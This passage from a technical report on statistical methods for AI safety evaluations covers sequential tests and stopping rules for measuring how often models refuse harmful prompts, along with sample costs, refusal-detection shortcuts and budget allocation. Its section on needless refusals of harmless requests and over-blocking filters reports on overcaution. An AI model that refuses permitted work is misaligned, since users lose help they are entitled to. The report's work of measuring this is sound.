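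Mohandas tested the rule on Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 40%, δ = 5% and at most 40 samples. The rule certified all the easy questions after an average of 9.3 samples and rejected all the hard ones, such as questions about future events, after an average of 6.1. It certified half of the medium questions and rejected the other half after an average of 14.7, so no question ended undecided. Mohandas also reports no hallucinations among the accepted answers and says this holds by construction, but the rule guarantees only a rate of at most 40%.

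The proof has a gap. Mohandas presents r as a stitched margin, and stitching requires the error shares of successive periods to add up to no more than δ. At n = 2^k, Hoeffding's inequality gives this margin an error of δ/(k + 1). The shares are therefore δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, reaching 2.45δ, or about 12%, by 32 samples. Shares of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) would add up to δ.

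The claim is false for a true rate of 50%. A fair coin fluctuates enough that the interval is certain to miss the true rate eventually, although this could take an extremely long time. Within 40 samples this error hardly matters, because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative. The rule would certify a question with a hallucination rate of exactly 40% in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

The reported sample counts do not match the published formula and settings. With a limit of 40%, the margin first falls to 0.4 at the 17th sample, so the rule cannot certify any question earlier, even if every answer is correct. This makes the reported average of 9.3 impossible. Rejection takes at least seven samples, even if every answer is a hallucination, so the reported average of 6.1 is also impossible. The experiments must have used a different formula or different settings, so their sample counts are not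 evidence for the published rule.

A valid rule could still stop about that quickly. The Beta(½, ½) mixture excludes a rate of 40% after ten correct answers in a row, or after five hallucinations in a row. It also needs far fewer samples when the limit is low. Mohandas's margin ignores the variance, so 40 correct answers can certify a limit no lower than 26%, and certifying a limit of 5% would take about 1,220 correct answers, compared with 116 for the mixture.

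### Is certified stopping too slow for small budgets?

A more pessimistic result comes from Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. Mouzouni put each benchmark question to a model up to 20 times and tried to stop as soon as the most common answer was certain. The certified rule compares the frequencies of the two most common answers after k samples, and stops when they differ by more than

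3 · √( ln(2k(k + 1)/δ) / (2k) )

At δ = 5%, this can't happen before the 53rd sample, even if all the answers agree, so the rule didn't stop early on any question. Mouzouni also tried a looser rule without a guarantee. On GPT-4.1 it used 9.9 to 10.5 samples on average, about the same as the fixed budget of ten. Mouzouni concludes that certified early stopping saves nothing at the budgets people typically use.

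That conclusion depends on which rule is used. Mouzouni's rule divides the error over every sample size, as the most wasteful of the confidence sequences compared earlier does. It also allows for an unlimited number of different answers, which is why it has the factor of 3.

To show that a model refuses a prompt more often than not, the evaluator has to exclude a refusal rate of 50%. After n identical labels, the uniform mixture has a wealth of 2^n/(n + 1), which is 16 at n = 7 and 28.4 at n = 8, so it certifies a majority after eight unanimous responses. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) describes a version that picks the candidate answer from a separate pilot sample and then bets only on rates above one half. If it spreads its bets evenly over those rates, it needs seven responses after the pilot, provided they are independent.

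Certified stopping can work even when the set of possible answers is unlimited. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) test whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most likely one. Their method bets on that answer against the current runner-up, and separately checks that no unseen answer could be more likely. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, where the open model Qwen3-30B gave highly concentrated answers, the method certified the model's answer in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. It took about 234 samples in a simulation with more varied answers. This is expected, because Ota and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers.

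Twenty samples can therefore be plenty to find out what a model usually does, but clearing a model at a 5% limit takes at least 59 responses under any of the methods described so far.

### Knowing when to give up

An evaluator can save samples by recognising early that the budget won't be enough and stopping. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for finding a model's most common answer within a fixed budget, with an option to give up.

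The rule tracks the gap between the observed frequencies of the top two answers and subtracts a margin of error to get a cautious gap, d. If d reaches a threshold, the rule keeps sampling only until it sees a sufficiently long run of identical answers, then returns the most common answer overall. If d hasn't reached the threshold by a set point, the rule asks whether the N remaining samples could settle the matter. With K possible answers and a target error of p*, it continues only if

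(K − 1) · exp(−N·d²/2) ≤ p*

With two possible answers and a target error of 5%, this requires N to be at least 6/d². A cautious gap of 0.2 needs 150 more samples, and a gap of 0.1 needs 600. If the budget is smaller than that, the rule returns no answer.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the rule never passed this check, so it never used the rest of its budget. By default, 50 of 200 samples remain at that point, so passing would require d to be at least 0.35, and a gap that large would already have crossed the threshold of 0.1. In effect, the rule gives up whenever the threshold hasn't been reached by this check. Liu and colleagues note that giving up reflects this rule and this budget, and doesn't prove that the question is unanswerable. In one simulation with a true gap of 0.2 and a budget of 500, the rule gave up in 43% of runs although the budget was sufficient.

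They also tested the rule on 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B and at most 16 samples per question:

| | GSM8K (easier) | MATH (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Average samples, all questions | 6.21 | 7.76 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a fixed eight samples, all questions | 88.8% | 70.0% |

The higher accuracy comes from dropping questions, but a majority vote over all 16 samples would have been correct on 10 of the 15 questions dropped from GSM8K and 26 of the 40 dropped from MATH. The confidence intervals also overlap, so with 80 questions the accuracy gain isn't established.

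These results carry no guarantee, because Liu and colleagues ran the rule in its "practical" mode, which sets the margin at two standard errors and doesn't correct for checking the data repeatedly. In the "certified" mode, the probability of giving a wrong answer is at most p* + δ, but this mode needs far more samples. In simulations with a gap of 0.8 and a budget of 1,000, the certified mode used 997 samples on average and the practical mode used 14. With a gap of 0.4, the certified mode gave an answer in only 3% of runs. The practical mode is unreliable on close cases. With a gap of 0.05, it gave an answer 18% of the time, and 31% of those answers were wrong, against a target of 5%.

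For two possible answers, most of the extra sampling seems to come from the implementation, although Liu and colleagues call it "a property of the guarantee rather than of the implementation". The next table compares the number of samples at which the certified margin first allows a decision with the minimum from Agrawal and colleagues' theorem. Both numbers are for showing a gap of at least 0.1 (a split of 55% to 45% or wider).

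| True split | Certified margin | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 10% | 199 | 10 |
| 70% to 30% | 1,960 | 64 |
| 60% to 40% | about 21,800 | 588 |

No real test can reach the minimum without knowing the true split, but a betting sequence should come much closer to it than a factor of 20 to 37. Liu and colleagues list betting sequences first among their planned improvements.

### Stopping because the estimate looks stable

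A stable estimate does not by itself show how likely a wrong decision is, though many people stop sampling when they see one. Suppose an evaluator stops once the observed non-refusal rate has stayed the same for 20 responses, and clears the prompt if that rate is below 5%. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of 5% has a 36% chance of starting with 20 refusals, which is enough to pass.

Like the Wald interval, a margin based only on the observed variance can mislead because it shrinks to zero when all the responses agree. When Liu and colleagues used such a margin and let their rule stop after two samples, it certified a nonexistent gap in about 33% of runs. After they added a term that doesn't depend on the observed variance, this happened in none of 200,000 runs.

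Waiting for a run of identical labels is unreliable too. Eight matching labels in a row establish the majority response only if they come from the first eight samples. Similarly, a run of 59 refusals somewhere in a longer series doesn't establish that the non-refusal rate is below 5%. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time, an evaluator who waits for three identical labels in a row will wrongly conclude 27% of the time that the model usually doesn't refuse.

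Such rules can still be useful when stopping wrongly does little harm. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, stopping after two identical answers in a row gave 88.8% accuracy on GSM8K with 2.77 samples per question, the same accuracy as always taking 16 samples. Ota and colleagues note that the designers of these rules mostly wanted a better balance between accuracy and compute. An evaluator can reasonably use one to choose which prompts to sample further, as long as the final decision is based on a test with a stated error level.

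## What do wrong decisions and extra samples cost?

The running example allows a 5% chance of each kind of error, but the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Clearing a prompt that yields weapon instructions one time in 20 is usually worse than sending a sound model back for another review. An evaluator who can estimate, even roughly, how harmful each error is relative to the cost of a sample can work out which error levels to choose. In the running example, cutting the chance of a false clearance from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of consecutive refusals needed for clearance from 72 to 128.

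### The loss table

Let K be the cost of a false clearance, F the cost of a false alarm and c the price of one more sample. The evaluator then faces these losses:

| Decision | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | K |
| Flag | F | 0 |
| Draw another sample | c, then decide again | c, then decide again |

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) derives the best rule for problems of this kind, with explicit solutions for two actions when each sample adds the same loss. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) includes losses from both wrong decisions and experimentation in a general theory.

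The rule uses the posterior probability π, which is the probability that the rate is unacceptable given the labels so far. The evaluator starts from a prior π₀, based for example on earlier versions of the model, and updates it with the likelihood ratio L from Wald's test:

π/(1 − π) = [π₀/(1 − π₀)] · L

Clearing now costs πK on average, and flagging now costs (1 − π)F. If J(π) is the average cost from this point on under the best possible decisions, and π′ is the posterior after the next label, then

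J(π) = min{ πK, (1 − π)F, c + E[J(π′)] }

When π is 0 or 1, the evaluator is already certain, so another sample costs c and changes nothing. Stopping is therefore best near both ends. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* explains why sampling is best only in a single interval between them. The cost of continuing is a concave curve in π, and the cost of clearing is a straight line that starts below it. Once the line rises above the curve, it stays above. The same holds for flagging, starting from π = 1. The best rule is therefore to clear when π falls to a lower threshold, flag when it reaches an upper one, and keep sampling in between. If c is at least KF/(K + F), the two thresholds meet and the evaluator should decide at once, because even a sample that revealed the truth would cost at least as much as it could save.

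Since π rises and falls with L, two thresholds on π amount to two thresholds on L, which is Wald's test. According to QuantEcon, Wald and Wolfowitz showed the converse, that every such test is the best rule for some choice of losses, and derived their optimality theorem from it. An evaluator who picks error levels by habit has therefore chosen some losses without stating them. If one prompt in ten is unacceptable and both error levels are 5%, Wald's test clears a prompt when π falls to about 0.6% and flags it when π reaches 68%. These thresholds make sense only if a false clearance is far worse than a false alarm.

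Some recent evaluation software also takes costs into account. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that weighs the cost of evaluation against the quality of the final choice when picking the best of several models. It leaves calibrating the prior and handling costs that differ between evaluations to future work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when an estimate is precise enough, without using a loss table. But if a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking it, because missing a rare dangerous success is worse than collecting extra data. The factor of five is a rough substitute for assigning a loss to each of these outcomes, which nobody has done.

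### Ten times fewer false clearances

In Wald's test, cutting β from 5% to 0.5% moves the clearing boundary from −2.944 to −5.247. Each refusal lowers the score by 0.0412, so clearing the model takes 128 straight refusals instead of 72. With one non-refusal, it takes 168 samples in total instead of 112.

Now take 1,000 prompts, of which 900 have a non-refusal rate of exactly 1% and 100 have a rate of exactly 5%. The evaluator tests each of them separately:

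| Error levels | False clearances | False alarms | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5% | 5 | 26 | about 109,600 |
| False clearance 0.5%, false alarm 5% | 0.5 | 26 | about 191,400 |
| False clearance 5%, false alarm 0.5% | 5 | 3 | about 122,000 |

These figures are averages over many repetitions. A false alarm level of 5% would allow 45 false alarms, but overshoot keeps the actual rate at 2.9%.

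The stricter clearance rule requires about 82,000 more samples and prevents 4.5 false clearances, or about 18,000 samples for each one. Preventing a false alarm takes only about 500. Stricter clearance takes more because the evaluator needs stronger evidence of safety for each of the 900 good prompts, which raises their average from 113 samples to 203. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag mostly adds samples for the 100 bad prompts and the few good ones that would otherwise be flagged by mistake. At one cent per sample, preventing a false clearance costs about $180 and preventing a false alarm costs about $5.

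Whether $180 is too much depends on what the prompt asks for. It seems cheap for a request about nerve agents and expensive for one about song lyrics. The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for the best β. On a good prompt, the score falls by an average of 0.0247 per sample, so cutting β by 1% of its value takes about 0.01/0.0247 extra samples. It also removes 1% of the false clearances. The costs and benefits balance when

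100 · β · K = 900 · c/0.0247, or β ≈ 364 · c/K

A false clearance level of 5% is therefore about right if a false clearance is as bad as drawing 7,300 samples, and 0.5% if it is as bad as drawing 73,000. Few evaluators could estimate K confidently, but they can usually tell which of these two figures is closer to it.

The best β also depends on the share of bad prompts. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad, the best β for the same K would be 11 times as high, because the extra samples would catch fewer bad prompts. Choosing β this way minimises the total loss over the set, but it gives weak protection against any particular bad prompt. An evaluator who has to vouch for individual prompts should first set a ceiling on β, then use the loss table only to decide whether to go lower.

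### When refusing is the fault

For a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen program, refusing is the mistake. The evaluator can use the same test with the labels swapped, treating a 1% refusal rate as acceptable and a 5% rate as unacceptable. With both error levels at 5%, the evaluator clears the prompt after 72 answers in a row without a refusal, and flags it if the model refuses twice in the first eight responses.

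Which error is worse usually changes too. A false clearance now means that one user in 20 gets a needless refusal and has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A false alarm may lead the developer to loosen refusal training that was working, which could make the model answer harmful requests more often. An evaluator who considers false alarms worse should cut their rate to 0.5% and leave false clearances at 5%. Clearing the model then takes 73 answers in a row, while flagging it takes four refusals in the first 32 responses. For a model that answers questions about medical emergencies, however, a needless refusal could be the worst outcome.

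A system that judges requests without looking at the responses may block many of them needlessly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected responses from seven open models to 6,000 prompts. Public datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, and a filter that followed those labels would reject that 53%, but only 8.5% of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from any model. This gap overstates how much help users would lose, though, because refusals counted as safe responses, and users lose little when a filter blocks a prompt that the model would have refused anyway.

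An evaluation that covers both harmful and harmless requests therefore needs two limits and two sets of error levels. A model that refuses everything would pass on the harmful requests and fail on the harmless ones, but a single refusal rate would not show this. Overall accuracy treats refusing a harmless request as equally bad as answering a harmful one.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a method for preserving refusals, using 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2, a variant that was slower to rule out a refusal raised the share of correct decisions from 83.8% to 85.3% on one benchmark, but lowered it from 90.9% to 88.0% and from 89.4% to 84.0% on two others. Whether the variant is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often each kind of request occurs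 in use.

### What makes up the price of a sample

Even cheap samples add up. In Pilditch's example, testing one model on 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five repetitions, takes a million calls. In some tests of AI agents, a single task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

The price of a sample has four parts: the tokens of the prompt, the tokens of the response, the judge's work and the waiting time. Suppose that a response token costs five times as much as a prompt token, the prompt has 50 tokens and the response 125. The judge is a model with the same prices, which reads the prompt, the response and 400 tokens of instructions, and writes ten tokens. In units of one prompt token, the costs are:

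| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 50 |
| Response | 625 |
| Judge | 625 |
| Total | 1,300 |

Judging a response here costs as much as generating it, mostly because of the judge's instructions. For this reason, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced their scoring method's default commercial judge with an open model run on their own hardware. They had to score up to 25 responses from each of four models to each of 2,446 prompts, or nearly 245,000 responses in total. The two judges gave similar but not identical scores in a check of 200 responses.

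Repeating the prompt takes little compute because a server can keep the results of its first pass over the prompt, known as the KV cache, and start each new response from there.

Waiting time matters more for a sequential test than for a fixed one, since the evaluator needs each label before deciding whether to continue. If a response and its label take ten seconds, 72 samples in a row take 12 minutes. Testing many prompts at once makes most of these waits overlap. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw 20 responses at a time and check after each batch, which wastes at most 19 samples per prompt. Wald's argument for the boundaries still holds when the evaluator checks less often. Slow evaluations also leave less time to fix a problem before release, as Pilditch notes.

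### Recognising a refusal from its opening words

An evaluator can recognize most refusals from their first few words. Of the 91 refusals that Qwen 2.5 7B gave to one set of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". The evaluator could stop generating at that point and skip the judge.

Howard, Su and colleagues use this regularity to stop high temperatures from weakening refusals. Their software starts a greedy response and, after each of the first three tokens, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text doesn't match any of them, the software discards it and samples an ordinary random response from the stored prompt. If the text matches at all three checks, greedy decoding continues and the user gets the greedy response. The list combines general openings with 2 to 20 learned for each model. At least 98% of the training responses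 that began with a learned opening had to be refusals.

On prompts that the models didn't refuse, the check used 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model, while generating a greedy response capped at 128 tokens took 122 to 127. The check raised the median response time by 2–4%, whereas generating the full greedy response nearly doubled it.

An evaluator would have to make one change to the procedure. When the opening of a sampled response doesn't match the list, the evaluator must let that response continue and send it to the judge. Discarding it and sampling another would replace some non-refusals with refusals, making the measured rate too low.

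The list isn't enough on its own to identify refusals. Under greedy decoding, it missed 2.5% of refusals from Llama 3.1 and 20.3% from Qwen 2.5, mostly because the responses deflected the request or used unlisted wording. If every miss counted as a non-refusal, a model that fails to refuse 1% of the time would appear to do so 3.5% or 21% of the time. On harmless prompts, the same misses would hide needless refusals and make the model look better than it is.

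Using the list as a first filter avoids this problem. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, describes the general approach of giving easy cases to a cheap judge and uncertain ones to a better judge. Suppose a match takes six tokens to generate and none to check, and every other response is completed and judged. At a true non-refusal rate of 1%, the average sample then takes about 120 tokens with Llama's miss rate and about 340 with Qwen's, down from 1,300. With Llama's miss rate, 128 filtered samples use about one-sixth as many tokens as 72 samples without the filter.

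The saving is probably smaller, because the miss rates come from greedy responses and randomly sampled ones vary more. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen 2.5's responses to prompts it had refused under greedy decoding diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any listed opening. The filter can also count a response as a refusal when it begins with an apology and then complies. If an opening correctly indicates refusal 98% of the time, the 2% error is large when the evaluator wants to tell 1% from 5%. A sensible precaution is to let a random share of the matching responses run to the end and have the judge check them.

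A more radical shortcut uses only the probabilities of the first token. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, trained a simple classifier on these probabilities and report F1 scores for refusals of 0.987 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. However, they labelled the examples by the type of prompt, so a harmful request counted as a refusal even if the model would have answered it. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise harmful requests rather than refusals. It also can't label individual samples, because the first-token probabilities are the same each time the model gets the same prompt.

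Harm takes longer to recognise than refusal. Mishra and colleagues found that after reading 30% of a response, classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its filter identified unsafe responses after 5–27% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark. Such filters are useful for stopping harmful text early but less suitable for measuring low rates of harmful responses. Even with the whole response, the best classifier in Mishra and colleagues' study wrongly marked about 1.1% of safe responses as harmful, which is more than the acceptable rate in the running example.

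### Why the saving shrinks for reasoning models

With a reasoning model, the evaluator has to generate the whole chain of thought before an apology can appear. If the reasoning takes 500 tokens and the answer 125, stopping six tokens into the answer saves only 19% of the tokens.

Stopping during the reasoning would save more, but whether the model will refuse may still be undecided at that point. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers from each. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the compliance score was 0.045 across all answers to a prompt and 0.003 across answers that shared a chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.212 and 0.108. Drawing several answers from one chain therefore saves computation but loses too much information to be worthwhile. With GPT-OSS-20B, the extra answers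 add almost no information.

Reasoning settles the outcome sooner in some models than in others. On prompts where reasoning mattered most, GPT-OSS-20B's outcome settled only gradually. The DeepSeek model's outcome was often settled after one sentence, as with the identity theft request, but not always. When its reasoning on a request about stealing personal information began with "I'm trying to figure out how to steal", 15 completions had an average compliance score of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.45. An evaluator who labelled these responses from the first sentence would get many of them wrong.

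In some models, the reasoning may even be a misleading sign of whether the model will refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimated the tendency to refuse from models' internal activity. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, this tendency stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end, whereas better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made refusals more frequent.

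Switching the reasoning off saves tokens, but it can change the rate the evaluator wants to measure. Howard, Su and colleagues disabled reasoning in the models that offer it, and Kainan and Zychlinski replaced it with an empty passage, so their results don't show how well either paper's shortcut works on a model that reasons before it answers.

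## How should a budget be spread over many prompts, and how much does an evaluation save?

An evaluator should usually spend the budget on new prompts when estimating a benchmark average, but has to repeat the same prompts to judge them individually. Rules that stop an evaluation early saved 57–97% of the planned samples in one set of tests and 80% in another, though such figures depend on how many samples were originally planned. Clever ways of choosing the next prompt have added much less to the savings.

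### New prompts or more repeats

Suppose the evaluator draws M prompts at random from all the requests they care about, collects n responses to each, and averages the labels. The variance of that average is

σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(M·n)

Here σ_b² is the variance between prompts in the true non-refusal rate p, and σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single response within a prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, while adding repeats shrinks only the within-prompt part.

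Take a model that answers a tenth of the harmful prompts 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Its average non-refusal rate is 5%, σ_b² is 0.0144 and σ_w² is 0.0331. With 1,000 responses to spend, the evaluator gets:

| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.69 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.79 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.33 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.74 points |

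One response to each of 268 prompts gives as precise an estimate as ten responses to each of 100. With 100 prompts, even unlimited repeats can't bring the error below 1.20 points. An evaluator who treats ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results will report an error of 0.69 points, about half the true figure.

Sampling several responses per prompt makes more sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs as much as k responses, the cheapest design for a given precision uses about √(k · σ_w²/σ_b²) responses per prompt. For this model, that is 15 if paying an expert to write and check each prompt costs as much as 100 responses.

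If the evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list, for example when comparing two versions of a model on the same benchmark, the choice of prompts is no longer a source of error and the between-prompt part drops out. All four designs in the table would then have a standard error of 0.58 points for the average over their own prompts.

None of this helps with individual prompts. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the evaluator expects 50 non-refusals whether every prompt has a rate of 5% or a tenth of them have a rate of 41% and the rest 1%. Two responses to each of 500 prompts are enough to tell these cases apart, because the evaluator expects about one prompt with two non-refusals in the first case and about eight in the second. But finding out which prompts are weak, and confirming that the others aren't, still takes dozens of responses per prompt.

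### Choosing which prompt to ask next

Wald's test already allocates more samples to some prompts than to others. Testing 100 prompts from the uneven model, with both error rates at 5%, takes about 10,200 samples on average, compared with 18,100 for the fixed plan. Each of the ten weak prompts needs only about five samples, so nearly the whole budget goes to the other 90.

Longjohn and colleagues go further and compare all the prompts before each draw. They want to know how many prompts have a refusal probability above a limit, and they treat the evaluation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. Each prompt is an option, and its reward is the drop in the variance of that number.

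Let γ be the probability, under a prompt's beta posterior, that its refusal probability θ is at or below the limit. The prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. If γ₁ is the value of γ after one more refusal and γ₀ its value after one more non-refusal, the expected drop from another response is

γ(1 − γ) − θ · γ₁(1 − γ₁) − (1 − θ) · γ₀(1 − γ₀)

The software runs the prompt with the largest expected drop, updates its posterior and repeats. Since θ is unknown, the greedy version (unrelated to greedy decoding) estimates the drop from the posterior mean of θ. Thompson sampling uses a random draw from the posterior instead, so it sometimes runs prompts that the greedy version would skip.

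The researchers ran both versions 1,000 times on stored responses, with an average budget of 50 responses per prompt, and compared them with asking every prompt equally often. On the 80 everyday prompts, they counted the prompts on which GPT-4o mini beats GPT-4.1 nano at least 75% of the time. Both adaptive versions reduced the variance faster than equal allocation. Their estimates settled after about 2,800 responses, while the equal-allocation estimate was still falling after 4,000. The greedy version did slightly better than Thompson sampling.

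On the 100 harmful prompts, neither version had a significant advantage, because an adaptive rule can save samples only on weak prompts, and about six of these were weak. With a limit of 95%, a prompt that the model has refused five times out of ten is clearly below the limit, so it contributes almost nothing to the variance. A prompt refused ten times out of ten still contributes 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, and one more response is expected to cut this by only 0.01. Equal allocation spends 300 of its 5,000 responses on the six weak prompts. Moving all 300 to the other 94 prompts would give each of them about three more, which is too few to matter.

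This will be common in refusal testing. If a model refuses nearly everything, the evaluator must see the same long run of refusals on nearly every prompt before clearing it, whatever order the prompts are tested in.

Results from earlier models might help by showing which questions are informative. Hsu and Shekhar tested this idea in July 2026 with confidence sequences for a new model's average accuracy on 500 questions. Their software predicts the model's chance of answering each question correctly, uses those predictions to pick questions, and stops when the confidence sequence reaches a target width, which ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. They simulated five kinds of new model, with average accuracies from 16% to 94%, and compared four ways of picking questions.

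No method was best in every case, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive. Combined with a betting confidence sequence, uniform picking did well in all five cases. Uneven picking can force the imaginary gambler behind the confidence sequence to bet more cautiously. To keep the estimate unbiased, the software divides the difference between each label and its prediction by the question's probability of selection. If it picks a question at a tenth of the uniform rate, a wrong prediction on that question counts ten times as much, and the gambler's bets have to be roughly ten times smaller to rule out going into debt.

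Two features of these simulations limit what an evaluator of refusals can conclude from them. Each simulated model had one fixed answer to each question, so asking again produced no new information. The software also checked only a grid of possible accuracies. Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut doesn't guarantee the stated error level in general, although coverage in their oracle simulations was consistent with 95%.

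*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research, found a small gain from choosing prompts and a large one from stopping early. The study ranked 17 to 46 models on each of three collections of preference data. For each pair of models, it ran two e-processes, one for each possible winner, and stopped when either reached its threshold. A language model chose the prompts by predicting which response people would prefer. This needed fewer samples than uniform choice in 57–59% of trials, where 50% would mean no benefit. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes, a popular strategy, beat uniform choice in only 12–38% of trials. With early stopping, the complete rankings used 7–22% of the available comparisons and agreed with the preference data almost as well as rankings that used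 all of them.

### Stopping when the average is precise enough

Pilditch's tool, which is called optstop and dates from August 2026, keeps the prompts and decides only when to stop. It assumes that each item i has its own success probability θ_i, with

ln(θ_i/(1 − θ_i)) = μ + σ · z_i

where z_i follows the standard normal distribution. The tool estimates the average level μ and the spread σ from all the items together. This pulls the estimate for an item with few responses towards the group's average, so that a couple of lucky answers don't count for too much.

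At regular intervals, the tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the average of the θ_i, a range that contains the average with probability 97% if the statistical model and its prior are right. By default, the tool stops when this interval is narrower than a width the user chose. A fallback rule fits a line through the most recent widths and ends the run when they have almost stopped shrinking. With the default settings, the fallback would not have ended any of the main test runs.

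Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of score type and difficulty, each with about 200 items and ten responses per item. Each evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, given a target width of five percentage points. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the samples. The mean score at the stopping point differed from the full result by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

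The 97% saving came from continuous scores, which carry more information per response than yes/no labels. With yes/no labels, the tool saved 59–84%. The 84% came from a set of hard mathematics problems, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5%. The tool would have stopped there after 318 of the 2,000 planned samples. This case is the closest to a refusal test, but the size of the saving depends on how many samples were planned. If the plan had been 400, stopping at 318 would have saved about 20%.

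Fixed random samples of the same size as optstop's were also about as accurate. But with optstop, the evaluator doesn't have to know the right size in advance, which is useful because that size depends on the rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

The savings apply to the average across prompts. After ten identical labels, the tool's interval for a single prompt is still about 25 percentage points wide, so an evaluation that stops once the average is precise enough leaves most individual prompts undecided.

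### The safeguard near zero

An estimate close to zero can look precise only because the rare event hasn't happened yet. To guard against this, optstop widens the interval fivefold. Pilditch tested the widening on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 samples and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 samples and estimated 0.8%.

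However, that experiment applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the default cut-off is 1%. With the default, the early estimate of 2.7% will not trigger the safeguard, and the evaluation will stop at 120 samples. Someone who expects rates of a few percent should raise the cut-off.

The safeguard also works only for averages near 0. If a model nearly always refuses, an evaluator who scores each refusal as 1 will get an average near 1, and the tool will treat the test as an easy case. The evaluator should score non-refusals as 1 instead, so that the safeguard covers the rare event.

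### What a narrow interval guarantees

When Optstop stops because its interval is narrow enough, it guarantees the interval's width but doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm or a false clearance. An interval from 0.8% to 5.7% is narrow enough to end the evaluation, yet it contains both rates of the running example. When the true rate is 50%, the tool keeps sampling long after the model is clearly unacceptable.

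The interval can also miss the true rate more often than its level suggests. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true overall rate about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and the model's indirect estimate of the overall rate, but the two-part variance accounts for almost all of it. With ten responses per simulated prompt, the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of the variance were equal. An interval that allows only for the within-prompt part is then too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces coverage from 94% to 82%.

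Optstop's interval thus reasonably describes the average over the tested prompts, but it is too narrow for a claim about harmful requests in general. Testing more prompts in the same way wouldn't fix this, because both parts of the variance shrink together.

Coverage fell to zero when the true rate was exactly 0 or 1. For numerical reasons, the tool keeps every θ_i between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its interval can't include either rate. It also can't measure a non-refusal rate of one in 1,000.

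These simulations used fixed sample sizes, so they don't show how early stopping affects coverage. Pilditch also replayed the yes/no and continuous test runs in 90 shuffled orders, and the interval at the stopping point contained the full run's average every time. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the order of the items, but the full run's average is also an estimate, based partly on the same responses.

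An evaluator who wants a stated error level can use a group-sequential design. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the records of 206 models that answer questions about images. It used Pocock's method, which applies the same significance level at every planned check and sets it stricter than the overall error level. With five checks and an overall error of 5%, for example, the level at each check is about 1.6%.

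The researchers started with 600 of the benchmark's roughly 14,400 questions and added 100 at a time until they knew the average score to within a chosen margin. A margin of 2.5 points took 20% of the questions, 2 points took about 30%, and 1.5 points took about half. Going from 8,000 questions to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points wide to 2.7, whereas the usual square-root law predicts about 2.2. The benchmark averages several datasets with equal weight, and the small, variable ones cause most of the error. A refusal benchmark that gives equal weight to each category of harm has the same weakness if some categories contain only a few prompts.

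Comparing each model with a threshold used less of the evaluation budget than estimating every model's score. Arviv and colleagues used 50% of the total budget to measure every model to within 2 points. They used 30% when they dropped models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points and measured only the rest to within 2 points.

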